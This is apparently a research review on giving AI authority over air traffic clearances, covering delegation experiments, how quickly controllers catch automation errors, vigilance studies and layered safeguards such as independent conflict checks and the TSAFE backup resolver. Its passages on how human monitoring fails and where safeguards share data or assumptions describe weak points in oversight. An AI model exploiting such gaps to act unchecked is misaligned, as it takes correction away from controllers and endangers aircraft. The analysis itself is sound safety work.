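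De Rooij contrasts two approaches to automating cars. Tesla has gradually added functions to cars that a driver must supervise, while Waymo's taxis drive themselves but only in specified areas. A sector that followed Waymo's approach would give routine flights to the software and complicated ones to the controller. Each would manage whole flights, and neither would have to repeat the other's work.

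The comparison favours Path B partly because of its definitions. Hendrickx describes the technology-centred stage as one developed without enough attention to operators' needs, which makes any route through it look bad. The slides also call that stage inevitable on Path A, although a service provider could introduce advice and stop there.

The best-known plan for delegation, from the Maastricht control centre, starts with approval mode. De Rooij reports that the first level of ARGOS, the centre's planned control system, would suggest plans for all flights and carry out those the controller approved. Maastricht intends to use this level to test the system and earn controllers' trust. At the next level, ARGOS would control the flights allocated to it, while the controller would handle the others and could take any flight back.

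The quiet night traffic that ARGOS might handle by itself suits Path B, but it makes the promise of real work for both the controller and the software harder to keep. If a sector has six aircraft and the software takes five, the controller has one flight to handle and five to supervise. Hendrickx notes that when traffic was low during the COVID-19 pandemic, Maastricht's controllers found the work boring and needed intensive training to stay competent. A night trial may therefore need to reserve a minimum number of flights for the controller, even if the software could handle them all.

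### What happened when controllers shared a sector with software

For the dissertation, De Rooij tested this kind of division with professional controllers from Maastricht. In the first experiment, six of them each spent 90 minutes handling the same simulated traffic above the Netherlands and Germany, with 15 to 30 flights in the airspace at a time. They could delegate any flight to a rule-based program or take it back at any time. The program suggested how to divide the traffic, using a different scheme for each controller. De Rooij recorded whether the controller or the program handled each flight, which clearances each issued, and how the controllers rated their workload every three minutes.

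Most of the controllers largely ignored the software's suggestions, but they readily delegated flights to it. They kept flights under their own control for only 23% of total flight time, yet issued 51% of all clearances. They often took a flight back for less than a minute to give it a shortcut that the software couldn't issue. Workload ratings were not lower when a larger share of flights was automated.

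In the most revealing event, a delegated flight came into conflict with one that the controller was handling, and under the experiment's rules the controller had to resolve it. He did not notice the problem until the conflict alert went off, because the display showed delegated aircraft in blue and this one emerged from what he called "a sea of blue aircraft". All six controllers said they paid less attention to delegated flights, although they knew they were still responsible for them.

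The second experiment divided the traffic more carefully to reduce such mixed conflicts. Fourteen controllers licensed for the Brussels sectors each handled the same 25 minutes of traffic twice, in a scenario based on real flights from September 2023. About half the flights went to the software, and this time the controllers couldn't change the allocation. The software warned of mixed conflicts up to eight minutes ahead but left the controller to solve them.

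In one run, a simple rule gave the software all flights that needed a level change of less than 5,000 feet, plus all arrivals to and departures from Amsterdam. For the other run, de Rooij simulated the flights in advance and found pairs likely to come within 10 NM of each other. Both flights in a pair went to either the controller or the software, so that one of them could resolve the conflict alone. Half the controllers started with each version. An eye tracker recorded where they looked, and the simulator logged their clearances, the distances flown and their use of a tool that measures how close two aircraft will pass.

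Keeping interacting flights together changed what the controllers worked on. They used the measuring tool about 18 times in each run. With the simple division, they mostly checked mixed pairs, in which they controlled only one of the flights, but with the interaction-based division, much of their checking was also of pairs in which they controlled both. Nine of the 14 controllers preferred the interaction-based division, two preferred the simple one and three had no preference. The distance flown hardly differed. Workload ratings differed significantly only in the last five minutes, when the simple division happened to give the controllers many more flights, so the experiment doesn't establish that the interaction-based division reduced workload.

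The short-term conflict alert went off eight times, each time for a different controller and always under the simple rule, mainly because the software brought Amsterdam arrivals down late, into the path of a westbound flight that the controller was handling. In real operations, an agreement between neighbouring sectors requires those arrivals to be at flight level 250 ten miles before the boundary point. The software planned descents to reach that level only at the point itself. The other six controllers avoided the alert by steering their own aircraft around the area.

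All the runs used the same traffic, so the eight alerts among 14 professionals mostly reflect one repeated flaw. They also show how delegation can shift work back to the controller. The software followed its own descent plan, and a person had to move another aircraft to accommodate it. The dissertation recommends that software follow the same agreements as controllers and resolve a mixed conflict itself when it can do so simply by changing its own flight.

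Another difficulty is deciding which flights are simple. In the Brussels sample, only 12 flights (14%) needed no change of level. Delegating those would be comparatively safe, but they already needed hardly any attention, so the controller would gain little. Allowing level changes of up to 5,000 feet raised the share to 36% but added flights more likely to meet other traffic. In a separate experiment, 15 controllers rated how complex individual flights were. They largely agreed on which nearby aircraft mattered, but de Rooij's model explained only about 16% of the variation in their complexity ratings. The model might still identify the easiest flights, but delegating those would help the controller least.

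### Where the two cases part

Both sides agree that people are poor at watching a machine that rarely needs correction. Advocates of advice therefore want the controller to keep making every decision, while advocates of delegation want the controller to make some decisions fully and leave the rest to the software. They disagree about whether attention will fail first in a controller approving the hundredth correct proposal or in a busy controller monitoring flights the software is handling.

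De Rooij's experiments cannot settle how much authority the AI should have at first, because they compared different ways of delegating and never tested software that only gave advice or needed a controller's approval. They also deliberately excluded automation failures, wind and voice radio. They show how professionals work beside software that behaves as intended, including when its rules are incomplete, but they do not measure how often a controller would catch a delegated flight climbing to the wrong level because the software had malfunctioned.

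Such catch rates determine how reliable the AI has to be. Suppose one AI clearance in 1,000 is wrong. If approvers catch 90% of the errors, one clearance in 10,000 gets through uncorrected. If controllers catch only half the errors on delegated flights, one in 2,000 gets through, and the AI would have to make a fifth as many errors to match approval mode. But if habit reduces the approvers' catch rate to 50% as well, approval mode lets through as many errors as delegation and still takes up the approvers' time.

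A decisive experiment would give the same controllers comparable traffic under advice, approval and delegation, with errors inserted on purpose in each condition. The main measure would be how many errors the controllers corrected before a loss of separation, including errors where delegated and human-handled flights met. Sessions would have to last longer than 25 minutes so that habits and boredom could develop. If controllers caught clearly more errors under approval than under delegation, at a workload they could sustain, advice and approval should come first. If they caught no more under approval and had less time left for difficult traffic, the case for delegation would be much stronger.

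Until someone runs that comparison, advice is the stronger candidate for the first mode for live altitude clearances, because it depends least on how often the AI makes mistakes in real traffic, which is the least certain quantity at the start. This reasoning applies only to live traffic, so delegation can be tested in simulators straight away.

### Altitudes and landing orders need different answers

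Altitude clearances can sometimes be divided between the software and the controller flight by flight. If an aircraft is cruising at flight level 380 with nothing near its path, the software can handle it without affecting the controller's traffic. The software can also manage a jet climbing toward the path of an aircraft the controller is handling, because it can stop the climb at flight level 330 without moving the other aircraft. If it controlled both, it could also turn the crossing aircraft, which is the advantage of keeping interacting flights together.

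A landing order can't be divided this way, because giving one aircraft a place takes it from another. Suppose the controller handles heavy A and heavy C while the software handles medium B and medium D. In the order A B C D, all three gaps between landings involve one aircraft from each side. Moving D ahead of C reduces that to two, but the software can't make the swap unless the controller delays C. In practice, the software would have to control the whole stream or none of it.

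Giving the AI a whole arrival stream wouldn't isolate it from other traffic. The simple rule in the Brussels experiment gave the software every Amsterdam arrival, and those flights still came into conflict with traffic crossing their path. Sending instructions by text is also a problem closer to the runway. De Rooij notes that international guidance rules out text messages for urgent, short-term instructions, and an approach controller gives many of those. The Delft simulations covered high-altitude airspace and didn't let controllers issue speed instructions, one of the main tools for spacing arrivals, so they offer little evidence about delegating the final sequence.

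For arrivals, the natural next step is to let the AI propose only the landing order. It might suggest moving one aircraft ahead of another, and the controller would accept or refuse, then issue each speed and heading as before. Controllers usually have time to reverse a bad landing order. Letting the AI issue the instructions too would be a much larger step, because it would then be separating aircraft where they fly closest together.

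## Can a supervising controller catch the AI's mistakes in time?

Some of the AI's mistakes would appear on the controller's display at once, others only after several minutes, and a few might never appear. Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that error detection depends on how visible the error is, how well the overseer can recognise it, and whether the available interventions work. In air traffic control, whether an intervention works depends mostly on time, because the correction has to reach a pilot and the aircraft has to respond before separation is lost.

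### What the mistakes look like

The first three examples in the table use the jet climbing from flight level 300 to 360, with traffic crossing at 340 in four minutes.

| Mistake | Example | What the controller could see | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level already occupied | AI clears the jet to 340 | The same level beside both aircraft | As soon as the clearance goes out |
| Climb rate the jet cannot achieve | AI clears the jet to 360, expecting 1,500 feet a minute, but it manages 1,000 | The jet is 500 feet lower than planned | After a minute |
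| Second conflict | AI turns the crossing aircraft behind the jet and towards a third aircraft | A new path that leads to other traffic | At once if the controller projects the path, otherwise minutes later |
| Broken agreement with the next sector | AI plans for an arrival to reach 250 at the boundary instead of 10 NM before it | A descent that looks normal | Near the agreed point, or when the next sector calls |
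| Landing order that keeps changing | AI puts D ahead of C, then C ahead of D, then D first again | An aircraft slows down, then has to speed up | After the second or third change |
| Bad input data | AI and display both receive the same wrong altitude | Nothing unusual | When a pilot or another sensor contradicts the data |

Assigning an aircraft to an occupied level is the simplest mistake to check for, because the controller only has to compare two altitudes. Knowing which two to compare is harder, because a sector with 15 aircraft contains 105 possible pairs, and a controller who did not choose the clearance may have no particular reason to compare the two in conflict.

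The slow climb is harder to judge. After one minute the jet is at 310 instead of 315, which could just mean the crew started late. After two minutes it is at 320 instead of 330, and the controller has one more minute to stop it at 330.

A controller can carefully check that a turn resolves one conflict and still miss a second conflict that the turn creates. An aircraft that turns 20 degrees at 480 knots is about 8 NM to one side of its old route after three minutes, so it could pass safely behind one aircraft while heading towards another.

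To notice a broken agreement, the controller has to remember what the agreement requires. The software in de Rooij's Brussels experiment broke such an agreement. Suppose an aircraft is due at flight level 250 ten miles before the boundary but reaches that level only at the boundary. At 420 knots, it covers those ten miles in 86 seconds. If it is descending at 2,000 feet a minute, it is almost 3,000 feet too high at the agreed point.

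The landing order can keep changing when two options are nearly tied. Suppose two orders differ by three seconds of total delay, and each new wind estimate shifts the predicted landing times by five seconds. The program may then switch to a different order at every update. Each order is reasonable by itself, so the controller can notice the problem only by remembering the earlier orders.

Bad data limits what any supervisor can do. If only the AI's copy of a flight plan is out of date, the AI's clearance may look odd on the controller's display, and the controller can question it. But if the display and the AI use the same wrong altitude, closer attention won't help, and the controller needs a second source of information, such as a pilot's report or an independent check.

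### A hundred seconds, step by step

Two aircraft are flying towards each other at flight level 340, each at 450 knots. The distance between them shrinks by 1 NM every four seconds. If they are 30 NM apart when the mistake becomes visible, they will be 5 NM apart after 100 seconds and will meet 20 seconds later.

The controller can prevent a loss of separation by sending one of the aircraft down to flight level 330. That descent takes 40 seconds at 1,500 feet a minute. The other times in this table are assumptions for a calm exchange on a free radio frequency. The table is worked out backwards from the deadline.

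| Step | Time needed (seconds) | Time left (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any step | – | 100 |
| The aircraft descends 1,000 feet | 40 | 60 |
| The crew sets the new level and starts down | 10 | 50 |
| The pilot reads back the clearance | 5 | 45 |
| The controller speaks the clearance | 5 | 40 |
| The controller chooses a solution | 15 | 25 |

That leaves 25 seconds to notice the problem. A crew that starts descending during the readback adds a few seconds. If another pilot is talking on the frequency for ten seconds, the margin falls to 15 seconds. If the controller also has to correct a wrong readback, which takes another ten, it falls to five.

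Turning one aircraft leaves even less time. If both aircraft keep the same speed and one turns through an angle θ when they are a distance D apart, then

closest distance = D × sin(θ/2)

If only one aircraft turns, by 30 degrees, it must be on its new heading while the two are still at least 19.3 NM apart to keep 5 NM between them. They reach that distance after 43 seconds. Speaking, readback and crew response take 20 seconds and choosing the solution takes 15, so the controller has eight seconds to notice the problem, minus the time the turn takes. Turning both aircraft by 30 degrees reduces the required distance to 10 NM, but the controller then has to instruct two crews.

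Starting distance matters more than a quick reaction. At this closing speed, every additional 15 NM gives the controller another minute. The time available also depends on the type of correction. If the AI has wrongly cleared the climbing jet to 340, the controller can stop it at 330 without any extra manoeuvre. At 1,500 feet a minute, the jet reaches 330 after two minutes. If choosing a solution, the radio exchange and the crew's response again take 35 seconds, the controller has 85 seconds to notice the mistake.

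A controller who catches a mistake before transmission avoids this delay. In approval mode, the controller rejects the clearance. In veto mode with a 15-second delay, the controller has only 15 seconds to notice the mistake and decide, but stopping the message leaves both aircraft on their existing clearances. On a delegated flight, the clearance has already gone out, so correcting it requires the full sequence of steps. In the head-on example, short-term conflict alert could alert the controller to the problem, but the remaining steps would still take 75 seconds.

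### How people perform when automation fails

The clearest warning about experienced controllers comes from two simulator experiments in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005). Fully qualified controllers used an aid that helped with conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, it improved their performance and reduced their workload. When it was inaccurate, they detected one particular conflict better without the aid than with it. Inexperience is unlikely to explain this result, since the participants were fully qualified. But a difference on one conflict does not show how often controllers miss automation errors in general.

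More automation can make a failure harder to handle. General Aviation News (2009) describes an experiment in which Arathi Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation. When the system failed, those who had worked with more automation were less able to detect impending collisions.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) measured the delay in seconds. They divided 204 university students equally between two versions of a simulated sector, which typically held eight aircraft at once. One version highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close. The other version resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet.

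Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios with ten conflicts in each. The automation handled eight of the ten correctly. In the first version it failed to highlight the other two, and in the second it failed to resolve them. The students then had to find each missed conflict and click on both aircraft to fix it.

Students using the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts. In the head-on example, that delay would use up almost half of the 25 seconds available for noticing the conflict, and the aircraft would come 3 NM closer together. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many missed conflicts they resolved, so an experiment that counted only successful corrections would not have shown the delay.

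The delay does not transfer directly to a real control room. The students had no voice radio, had only one way to fix a conflict and answered questions during a pause every three minutes. Professional controllers have years of practice at seeing conflicts, which could shorten the delay. Failures were also far more common than they could be in live use. A supervisor who has not seen a failure for months has much less reason to keep looking than one who expects one conflict in five to go wrong, which could lengthen the delay.

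Griffiths and colleagues tested missed conflicts, which would have existed without the automation. An AI that controls aircraft can also create a conflict between two aircraft by clearing one to the wrong level. The controller may have checked the pair a minute earlier and correctly judged it safe.

### Does attention fade during a quiet session?

A European project called MINIMA tested how controllers supervise automated arrivals, one of the two tasks this AI might take over. *Evaluation Results* (Berberian, Kraemer and colleagues, 2018) reports data from 13 of the 15 Italian controllers recruited. The controllers watched a simulated approach area where software planned the arrivals and sent the instructions. They were to step in only for conflicts or emergencies. About 100 aircraft appeared in each 45-minute scenario.

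Each controller worked through two scenarios. In one, the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, a computer estimated the controller's vigilance (readiness to notice rare events during a long watch) from electrical activity recorded at the scalp. The system checked this estimate every five minutes. If vigilance was mostly low, it gave the controller some traffic to handle manually or pointed out aircraft the controller had not been watching. When vigilance recovered, it automated more of the work again.

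The controllers spent significantly less time in the low-vigilance state with the adaptive system. They also looked at new aircraft sooner. With constant automation, they took an average of 390 seconds to first look at an aircraft after it appeared in periods of low vigilance, and 354 seconds in periods of high vigilance. With the adaptive system, they took an average of 378 and 249 seconds, respectively.

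The six and a half minutes and the 100 seconds in the head-on example measure different things. New aircraft in the trial appeared outside the approach area, where some could safely wait for attention. The adaptive system also sometimes enlarged the controller's area of responsibility, giving the controller more reason to look around. The trial supports the idea that extra tasks can keep a controller engaged, but each scenario had only one planned loss of separation, so it was poorly suited to measuring how many mistakes an engaged controller would catch.

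The estimate of vigilance is also uncertain. The researchers developed it with five controllers by looking for differences between the beginning and end of a monotonous session, and it distinguished the two periods with an average accuracy of 82%. A system that used it in service would sometimes give work to a controller who was already alert, or leave a drowsy one with nothing to do.

### Two recent studies with better results

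Some experiments find that supervisors miss failures, but in *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control* (Badea, de Rooij and colleagues, 2025), all 16 participants detected every failure. The participants, students and staff at Delft University of Technology, supervised a simulated sector for 67 minutes. Seven things went wrong: one loss of separation, four approaches to or entries into restricted airspace, and two departures through the wrong exit point. Two of the seven happened at the same moment in different parts of the screen.

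This is encouraging, especially after more than an hour of monitoring, but the task was easier than real supervision. About eleven aircraft were present at a time, all at flight level 290 and on predictable routes. Participants knew they were looking for anomalies, and circles around the aircraft helped them judge horizontal distance. None of the mistakes involved a wrong altitude or a slow climb. The study measured each person's reporting delay against the fastest participant's, so a perfect detection score does not mean every report came early enough to prevent harm.

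Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, studied 20 professional controllers in France and analysed data from 17. The controllers worked for eight minutes with extensive automation, eight with ordinary tools and eight with automation that malfunctioned. In the final phase, the software marked some conflicts as under control when it had done nothing to solve them. A supervisor would need to recognise this kind of false reassurance. Traffic was heavy, with more than 15 aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at once.

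The researchers found no significant change in performance between the three phases. Their main index was an expert's rating of the controller divided by the controller's self-rating, then divided by the time the controller took to answer an on-screen question. A controller with 2 out of 5 on both ratings would therefore score the same as one with 5 on both, if they answered equally quickly. The experts' ratings alone also did not change significantly, but neither measure counts missed conflicts.

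The order of the phases may also have helped. Every controller had spent the eight minutes before the malfunction doing the work with ordinary tools, so their knowledge of the traffic was fresh. A controller who has watched faultless automation since the start of a shift would have less fresh knowledge of the traffic.

*Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a review of research on lapses of attention, notes that controllers' shifts regularly exceed six hours. The experiments above lasted between 24 and 90 minutes, not counting training and breaks. They can reveal a slow response or a lapse during one session, but not how students or professionals would supervise an AI after months of seeing it work.

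### Over-reliance, the traffic picture and skill

A controller may fail to catch the AI's mistake in time for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies. The controller may not look because the AI is usually right, may look but not understand the situation, or may understand it but no longer be quick at solving it.

Over-reliance begins with a reasonable use of attention. After 500 correct clearances, the controller gains little by checking the next one and may have something more urgent to do. In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues warn that operators may turn their attention elsewhere and miss a situation that needs immediate action. Training can show controllers the AI's known failures so they learn where checking matters most. If the AI handles level cruise well but often misjudges heavy aircraft in a climb,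 the controller should spend more time checking climbs.

Telling controllers to trust the AI less might not help. Griffiths and colleagues asked students to rate their trust from 1 to 10 every three minutes. When students' trust was one point above their own average, they were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a conflict that the automation had missed. The researchers suggest that higher trust may have reflected a better understanding of what the automation would do. An earlier experiment by the same group found that rising trust slowed responses to failures, but the new experiment did not reproduce this result. A more useful goal is for controllers' trust to match the AI's reliability in each situation.

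Another way to keep people attentive is to show them threats more often. Airport security systems insert fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage, and Badea and colleagues cite research that found this improved detection. In their own experiment, half the participants also had to guide fictional flights through the automated traffic. These participants reported more concentration and less boredom, but some found the extra flights distracting. Five of the eight submitted false reports about real aircraft, compared with one of eight in the other group. Because everyone caught all the real anomalies, the experiment could not show whether fictional traffic improves detection.

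A controller can be fully alert and still lack the traffic picture. The label may show that an aircraft is descending but not why the AI assigned the descent or what it will assign next. Work by Mercer and colleagues indicates that taking part in conflict detection helps controllers keep the picture. But keeping them busy is not enough if the activity doesn't help them understand what the aircraft will do. Badea and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which regular questions about the traffic reduced the peak in workload after an automation failure but did not improve manual control afterwards.

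Rebuilding a lost picture of the traffic takes time that the controller may not have. At three seconds per label, reading the labels of eleven aircraft takes 33 seconds, which is more than the 25 seconds available for noticing the problem in the head-on example. The controller must then work out which flights will meet. Pham and colleagues therefore argue that any procedure for handing control back must allow for rebuilding the picture.

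Skill fades more slowly, over weeks or months without practice. IFATCA traces the concern to the psychologist Paul Fitts, who raised it in 1951, and to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Automation takes away the routine work that keeps people in practice and leaves them responsible for the cases it cannot handle.

Suppose a controller normally resolves 20 conflicts in a shift and an AI takes over all but 1% of them. The controller now resolves one conflict every five shifts, and it is likely to be an unusual one. The controller needs regular sessions of manual control, in a simulator or with suitable live traffic, because more careful monitoring won't replace the lost practice.

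No one has directly measured how quickly controllers would lose the skills needed to supervise this kind of AI. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research on airline pilots, including a study that found flight-deck automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. Pilots' experience is relevant, but a controller's main skill is predicting how flight paths will interact, which may fade at a different rate from the ability to handle an aircraft.

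Eye tracking and replays can help show why a controller missed an error. If the controller never looked at the two aircraft, the likely cause is over-reliance or a lapse of vigilance. If the controller looked at both but expected the AI to stop the climb, the cause was an incomplete picture. If the controller recognised the conflict but chose a solution that was too slow, practice may help.

The remedies can also work against each other. Giving controllers more manual work preserves their skills and helps them keep track of the traffic, but it adds to their workload. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, each one-point rise in workload above a student's own average made the student 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the automation had missed. Greater fatigue also made success less likely. Controllers may therefore need more manual work in quiet sectors and less in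 busy ones.

### When imperfect automation still helps

Human oversight of the AI should be judged by comparing how many dangerous situations remain unresolved with the AI and without it, not by whether the supervising controller catches every mistake. Controllers working without such automation also miss conflicts, particularly when tired, bored or overloaded, and these lapses appear repeatedly in incident and accident records.

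*Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* found that advice can help even when it is sometimes wrong. Twenty-four participants, half in medium traffic and half in heavy traffic, worked manually, with reliable advice, and with advice that could lead to a second conflict, either soon after the first or later. Overall, the aid improved performance and reduced workload compared with manual control. It did not reduce participants' awareness of the traffic, which weakens the claim that automation always does.

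People can become worse at catching an aid's failures while overall safety improves. Suppose controllers without an aid miss 20 of 1,000 conflicts. An aid misses ten, and controllers who have come to rely on it catch only half of those. Together, they miss five conflicts instead of 20. But if the aid missed 200, as it would at the 80% reliability in the students' experiment, controllers would have to catch 180 of them to match their performance without it.

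An AI that issues clearances can create conflicts as well as miss them, which changes the calculation. Suppose it resolves conflicts as well as the better aid, leaving five unresolved after the controller's checks, and issues 20,000 clearances over the same period. If one clearance in 1,000 creates a new conflict and the controller catches half of these, another ten get through, for a total of 15, which is still fewer than 20. If two in 1,000 do, the total rises to 25. Controllers also create some conflicts, so a fair comparison would add those to the 20 and allow the AI a somewhat higher error rate.

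The experimental evidence for these benefits is stronger when automation gives advice than when flights are delegated to it. In the two studies of conflict aids, the aids that improved performance supported people's decisions, while the students' slower corrections occurred with automation that acted by itself.

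## What safeguards should stand between the AI's decision and the aircraft?

Supervising controllers will miss some of the AI's mistakes, so other safeguards have to stop a bad clearance before it causes a collision. Existing safeguards include readback and TCAS. An air navigation service provider would have to add others, most importantly a separate conflict check on every clearance, and these would help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons from the rest.

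### One clearance, from decision to cockpit

Suppose the AI decides to clear the jet from the earlier example straight from flight level 300 to 360, expecting it to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. Other traffic will cross at 340 in four minutes.

The limits of the operational domain apply before that decision. They might allow the AI to work only above flight level 290, with no storms in the sector and no more than 12 aircraft. Such limits keep the AI out of untested conditions, but they don't prevent a mistake on an ordinary day. The limits can also restrict the size of an altitude change. In a NASA simulation described in *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010), software could send altitude changes of up to 2,200 feet by itself but had to refer larger ones to the controller. Under that rule, the jet's 6,000-foot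 climb would need a person's agreement. The rule is crude, though, because even a 1,000-foot climb is dangerous if another aircraft is already at the new altitude.

An independent check should test the clearance next. Paielli, in *Tactical Conflict Resolution using Vertical Maneuvers in Enroute Airspace*, describes a test that would suit this purpose. It treats each aircraft as occupying every altitude between its present level and its cleared level. If the gap between two aircraft's ranges is at least the separation minimum, they stay separated at any climb rate, provided that both crews keep to their clearances. The check therefore doesn't need to forecast the climb. For example, a jet cleared from flight level 300 to 330 stays at least 1,000 feet below traffic at 340. If the AI clears it to 360 instead, the ranges overlap, and the check can reject the clearance or refer it to the controller.

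The check would also reject some safe clearances. Suppose one AI clearance in 1,000 is bad, and the check catches 95% of the bad ones but also rejects 2% of the good ones. Controllers would then see about 21 false rejections for each correct one, and might stop taking rejections seriously. So the AI should be unable to override the check. A controller who is sure that the direct climb is safe can issue it personally, which at least requires a deliberate decision.

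A clearance that passes the check goes to the controller for approval or veto. An airliner at 480 knots covers 2 NM during a 15-second veto period, so the check should run again at the moment of transmission.

Readback guards against transmission errors. In *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts*, Erzberger and Heere propose an automatic equivalent for clearances sent as data. The ground system retrieves a copy of the stored message from the aircraft's transponder and compares it with the original. A match shows that the message arrived intact, but not that the crew understood it.

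Once the crew has accepted the clearance, monitoring software can compare it with what the aircraft does. Suppose the controller has changed the clearance to flight level 330, but the crew selects 350. Software that reads the selected altitude can raise the alarm while the jet is still climbing through 310. If the software detects the error only when the jet passes 330, the jet will exceed Paielli's 200-foot tolerance around a cleared level eight seconds later, at a climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute. After that, only the conflict alert on the ground and TCAS in the cockpit remain as safeguards.

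| Error | Where it should stop | How it could get through |
|---|---|---|
| AI works in a storm it cannot handle | Operational domain limits | The weather data are old |
| AI clears the jet to an occupied level | Independent check | The check has the wrong cleared level for the other aircraft |
| AI expects too fast a climb | Independent check, then compliance monitoring | Both use the AI's climb forecast |
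| Crew mishears the level | Readback, then the selected altitude | The controller misses the wrong readback, and the aircraft doesn't transmit its selected altitude |
| Crew climbs through the cleared level | Compliance monitoring, then conflict alert and TCAS | Too little time remains |
| Jet's transponder reports an altitude 1,000 feet too low | Possibly nowhere | Every safeguard uses that altitude |

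The last error is the most troubling because the AI, the independent check and the controller's display would all take the jet's altitude from its transponder. SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)* confirms that conflict alert would too. TCAS on the other aircraft also uses that transponder's reply.

A safeguard can share the AI's assumptions as well as its data. Paielli's system takes climb rates from BADA, a EUROCONTROL database of aircraft performance that simulators also use. If engineers train an AI in a simulator based on BADA and then check its clearances with BADA, an error in the database affects both the training and the check. Paielli reduces this risk by testing a fast and a slow climb for each aircraft.

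Safeguards are much less effective when they share a weakness. If three safeguards each miss one error in ten and fail independently, one error in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 2% of errors come from data that all three share, and none of them can detect those errors, about one error in 48 gets through. Adding a fourth safeguard that uses the same data would make almost no difference.

### A simpler system behind the main one

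Heinz Erzberger's design for automated separation, which NASA's Ames Research Center developed as the Advanced Airspace Concept, puts a second, simpler resolver behind the main one. The main resolver handles conflicts from about 30 minutes to two minutes before a loss of separation. The second, the Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment (TSAFE), handles those less than two minutes away. The collision avoidance system TCAS remains on board in case both fail.

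A conflict that gets within two minutes probably means that the main resolver has failed or that an aircraft has left its expected path. Erzberger and Heere therefore designed TSAFE's resolution method to work without the main resolver's complex trajectory software. It uses only turns at a fixed bank angle followed by straight flight, all at constant speed. This reduces the problem to geometry and gives the crew a simple manoeuvre to fly.

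At such short range, the calculation has to include the turn itself:

turn radius = speed² / (g × tan(bank angle))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 480 knots and a 15-degree bank, the radius is about 12.5 NM, two and a half times the separation minimum. A 30-degree bank reduces it to 5.8 NM. In the earlier head-on example, a controller had eight seconds to notice the conflict if one aircraft could turn 30 degrees instantly. At 450 knots and a 15-degree bank, that turn takes 46 seconds, so it would already have been too late.

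Erzberger and Heere work through a case in which two aircraft, flying at 400 and 480 knots, are converging at right angles. If one aircraft turns 22.5 degrees with a 15-degree bank, that is enough to keep them 5 NM apart. A minute later, even if both aircraft turn with a 30-degree bank, they can stay at most 4.5 NM apart.

This is why TSAFE gives the controller a limited time to act. With two minutes left, it flashes a warning and shows the turn it is set to order. The controller can block the turn and take over the conflict, or order the turn at once. If the controller has done neither when one minute remains, TSAFE sends the turn itself. Near airports, both times would be about half as long. Erzberger and Heere describe all these times as estimates that still need to be tested in real-time simulation.

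The arrangement resembles veto mode, but the case for letting the AI act by default is stronger because two aircraft would lose separation if no one acted. In ordinary veto mode, the AI may disturb a safe situation if the controller does nothing.

Working from records of 100 losses of separation that officials had attributed to controller error, Paielli tested a version of TSAFE that used altitude changes. The simulation replaced the original flight paths with TSAFE's manoeuvres and allowed crews ten seconds to respond. Each row below adds one method to those above it.

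| Method added | Cases resolved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Reject altitude entries that would cause a conflict | 18 |
| Level an aircraft off temporarily during a climb or descent | 53 |
| Move an aircraft to another level | 72 |
| Ask the crew to confirm a level-off just short of other traffic | 84 |
| Correct missing or wrong altitude entries | 94 |

In one case, a controller cleared an aircraft at flight level 360 to descend to 280, although another was approaching almost head-on at 350. The two aircraft lost separation 39 seconds later and came within 2 NM and 300 feet of each other. TSAFE rejected the descent as soon as the controller entered it. This kind of check should suit an AI well, because software can run it on every AI clearance before sending it, whereas human controllers sometimes give a clearance by voice before typing it in.

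In some cases in the last row of the table, the controller had cleared an aircraft by voice without entering the new level, or a crew had accepted a clearance meant for another flight. No alerting system could have predicted those conflicts in time. Paielli resolved ten more cases only by giving TSAFE the altitude that the crew intended to fly.

All 100 cases came from human mistakes, and an AI may fail in ways that people don't, so the 94 successes don't show how often such a system would catch AI errors. The count also leaves out the safe clearances that the system would reject in a normal day's traffic.

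In the simulation by Homola and colleagues, six current FAA managers and four retired controllers worked with both resolvers, supervising high-altitude sectors with about 1.5 or two times the traffic of the day. More than 99% of conflicts were resolved, but there were 20 losses of separation, 18 of them at the higher traffic level. The short-range system was used regularly, accounting for 12% to 24% of the clearances sent to resolve conflicts, depending on the conditions. Over half of its manoeuvres took place in one small sector full of climbing and descending aircraft. One participant said that controller and automation "fought against each other at times".

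Those results weaken the assumption that close-range conflicts will be rare. If the backup has to act often, its failures matter more. A quarter of the close-range conflicts went unresolved in an earlier NASA simulation, in which controllers had TSAFE's help in only some runs.

A backup is harder to build near airports, because an alert that assumes aircraft will fly straight could go off whenever two streams of arrivals are about to turn onto parallel paths. *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace* describes a prototype that instead combines flight plans, departure procedures and arrival routes to predict where aircraft will go.

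An AI can also test its own plans. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a Project Bluebird agent that simulates up to an hour of traffic with different winds and slow pilot responses before it issues a clearance. It also simulates 15 minutes in which no aircraft receives further instructions, and it looks for another plan if separation would fail. So far Mallard has had only initial tests in simplified scenarios.

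Testing for lost communication is a good requirement for any AI that assigns altitudes. But Mallard runs this test itself, using the same digital twin it plans with. If the twin simulates heavy jets climbing too fast, Mallard will choose a bad climb and its test will pass it. A service provider would still need a separate check.

### What the controller's screen can add

Explanations might help controllers spot wrong advice that has passed the automatic checks. The European project MAHALO, part of the SESAR research programme, tested whether explanations changed how controllers responded to advice and whether matching the advice to each controller's own style helped.

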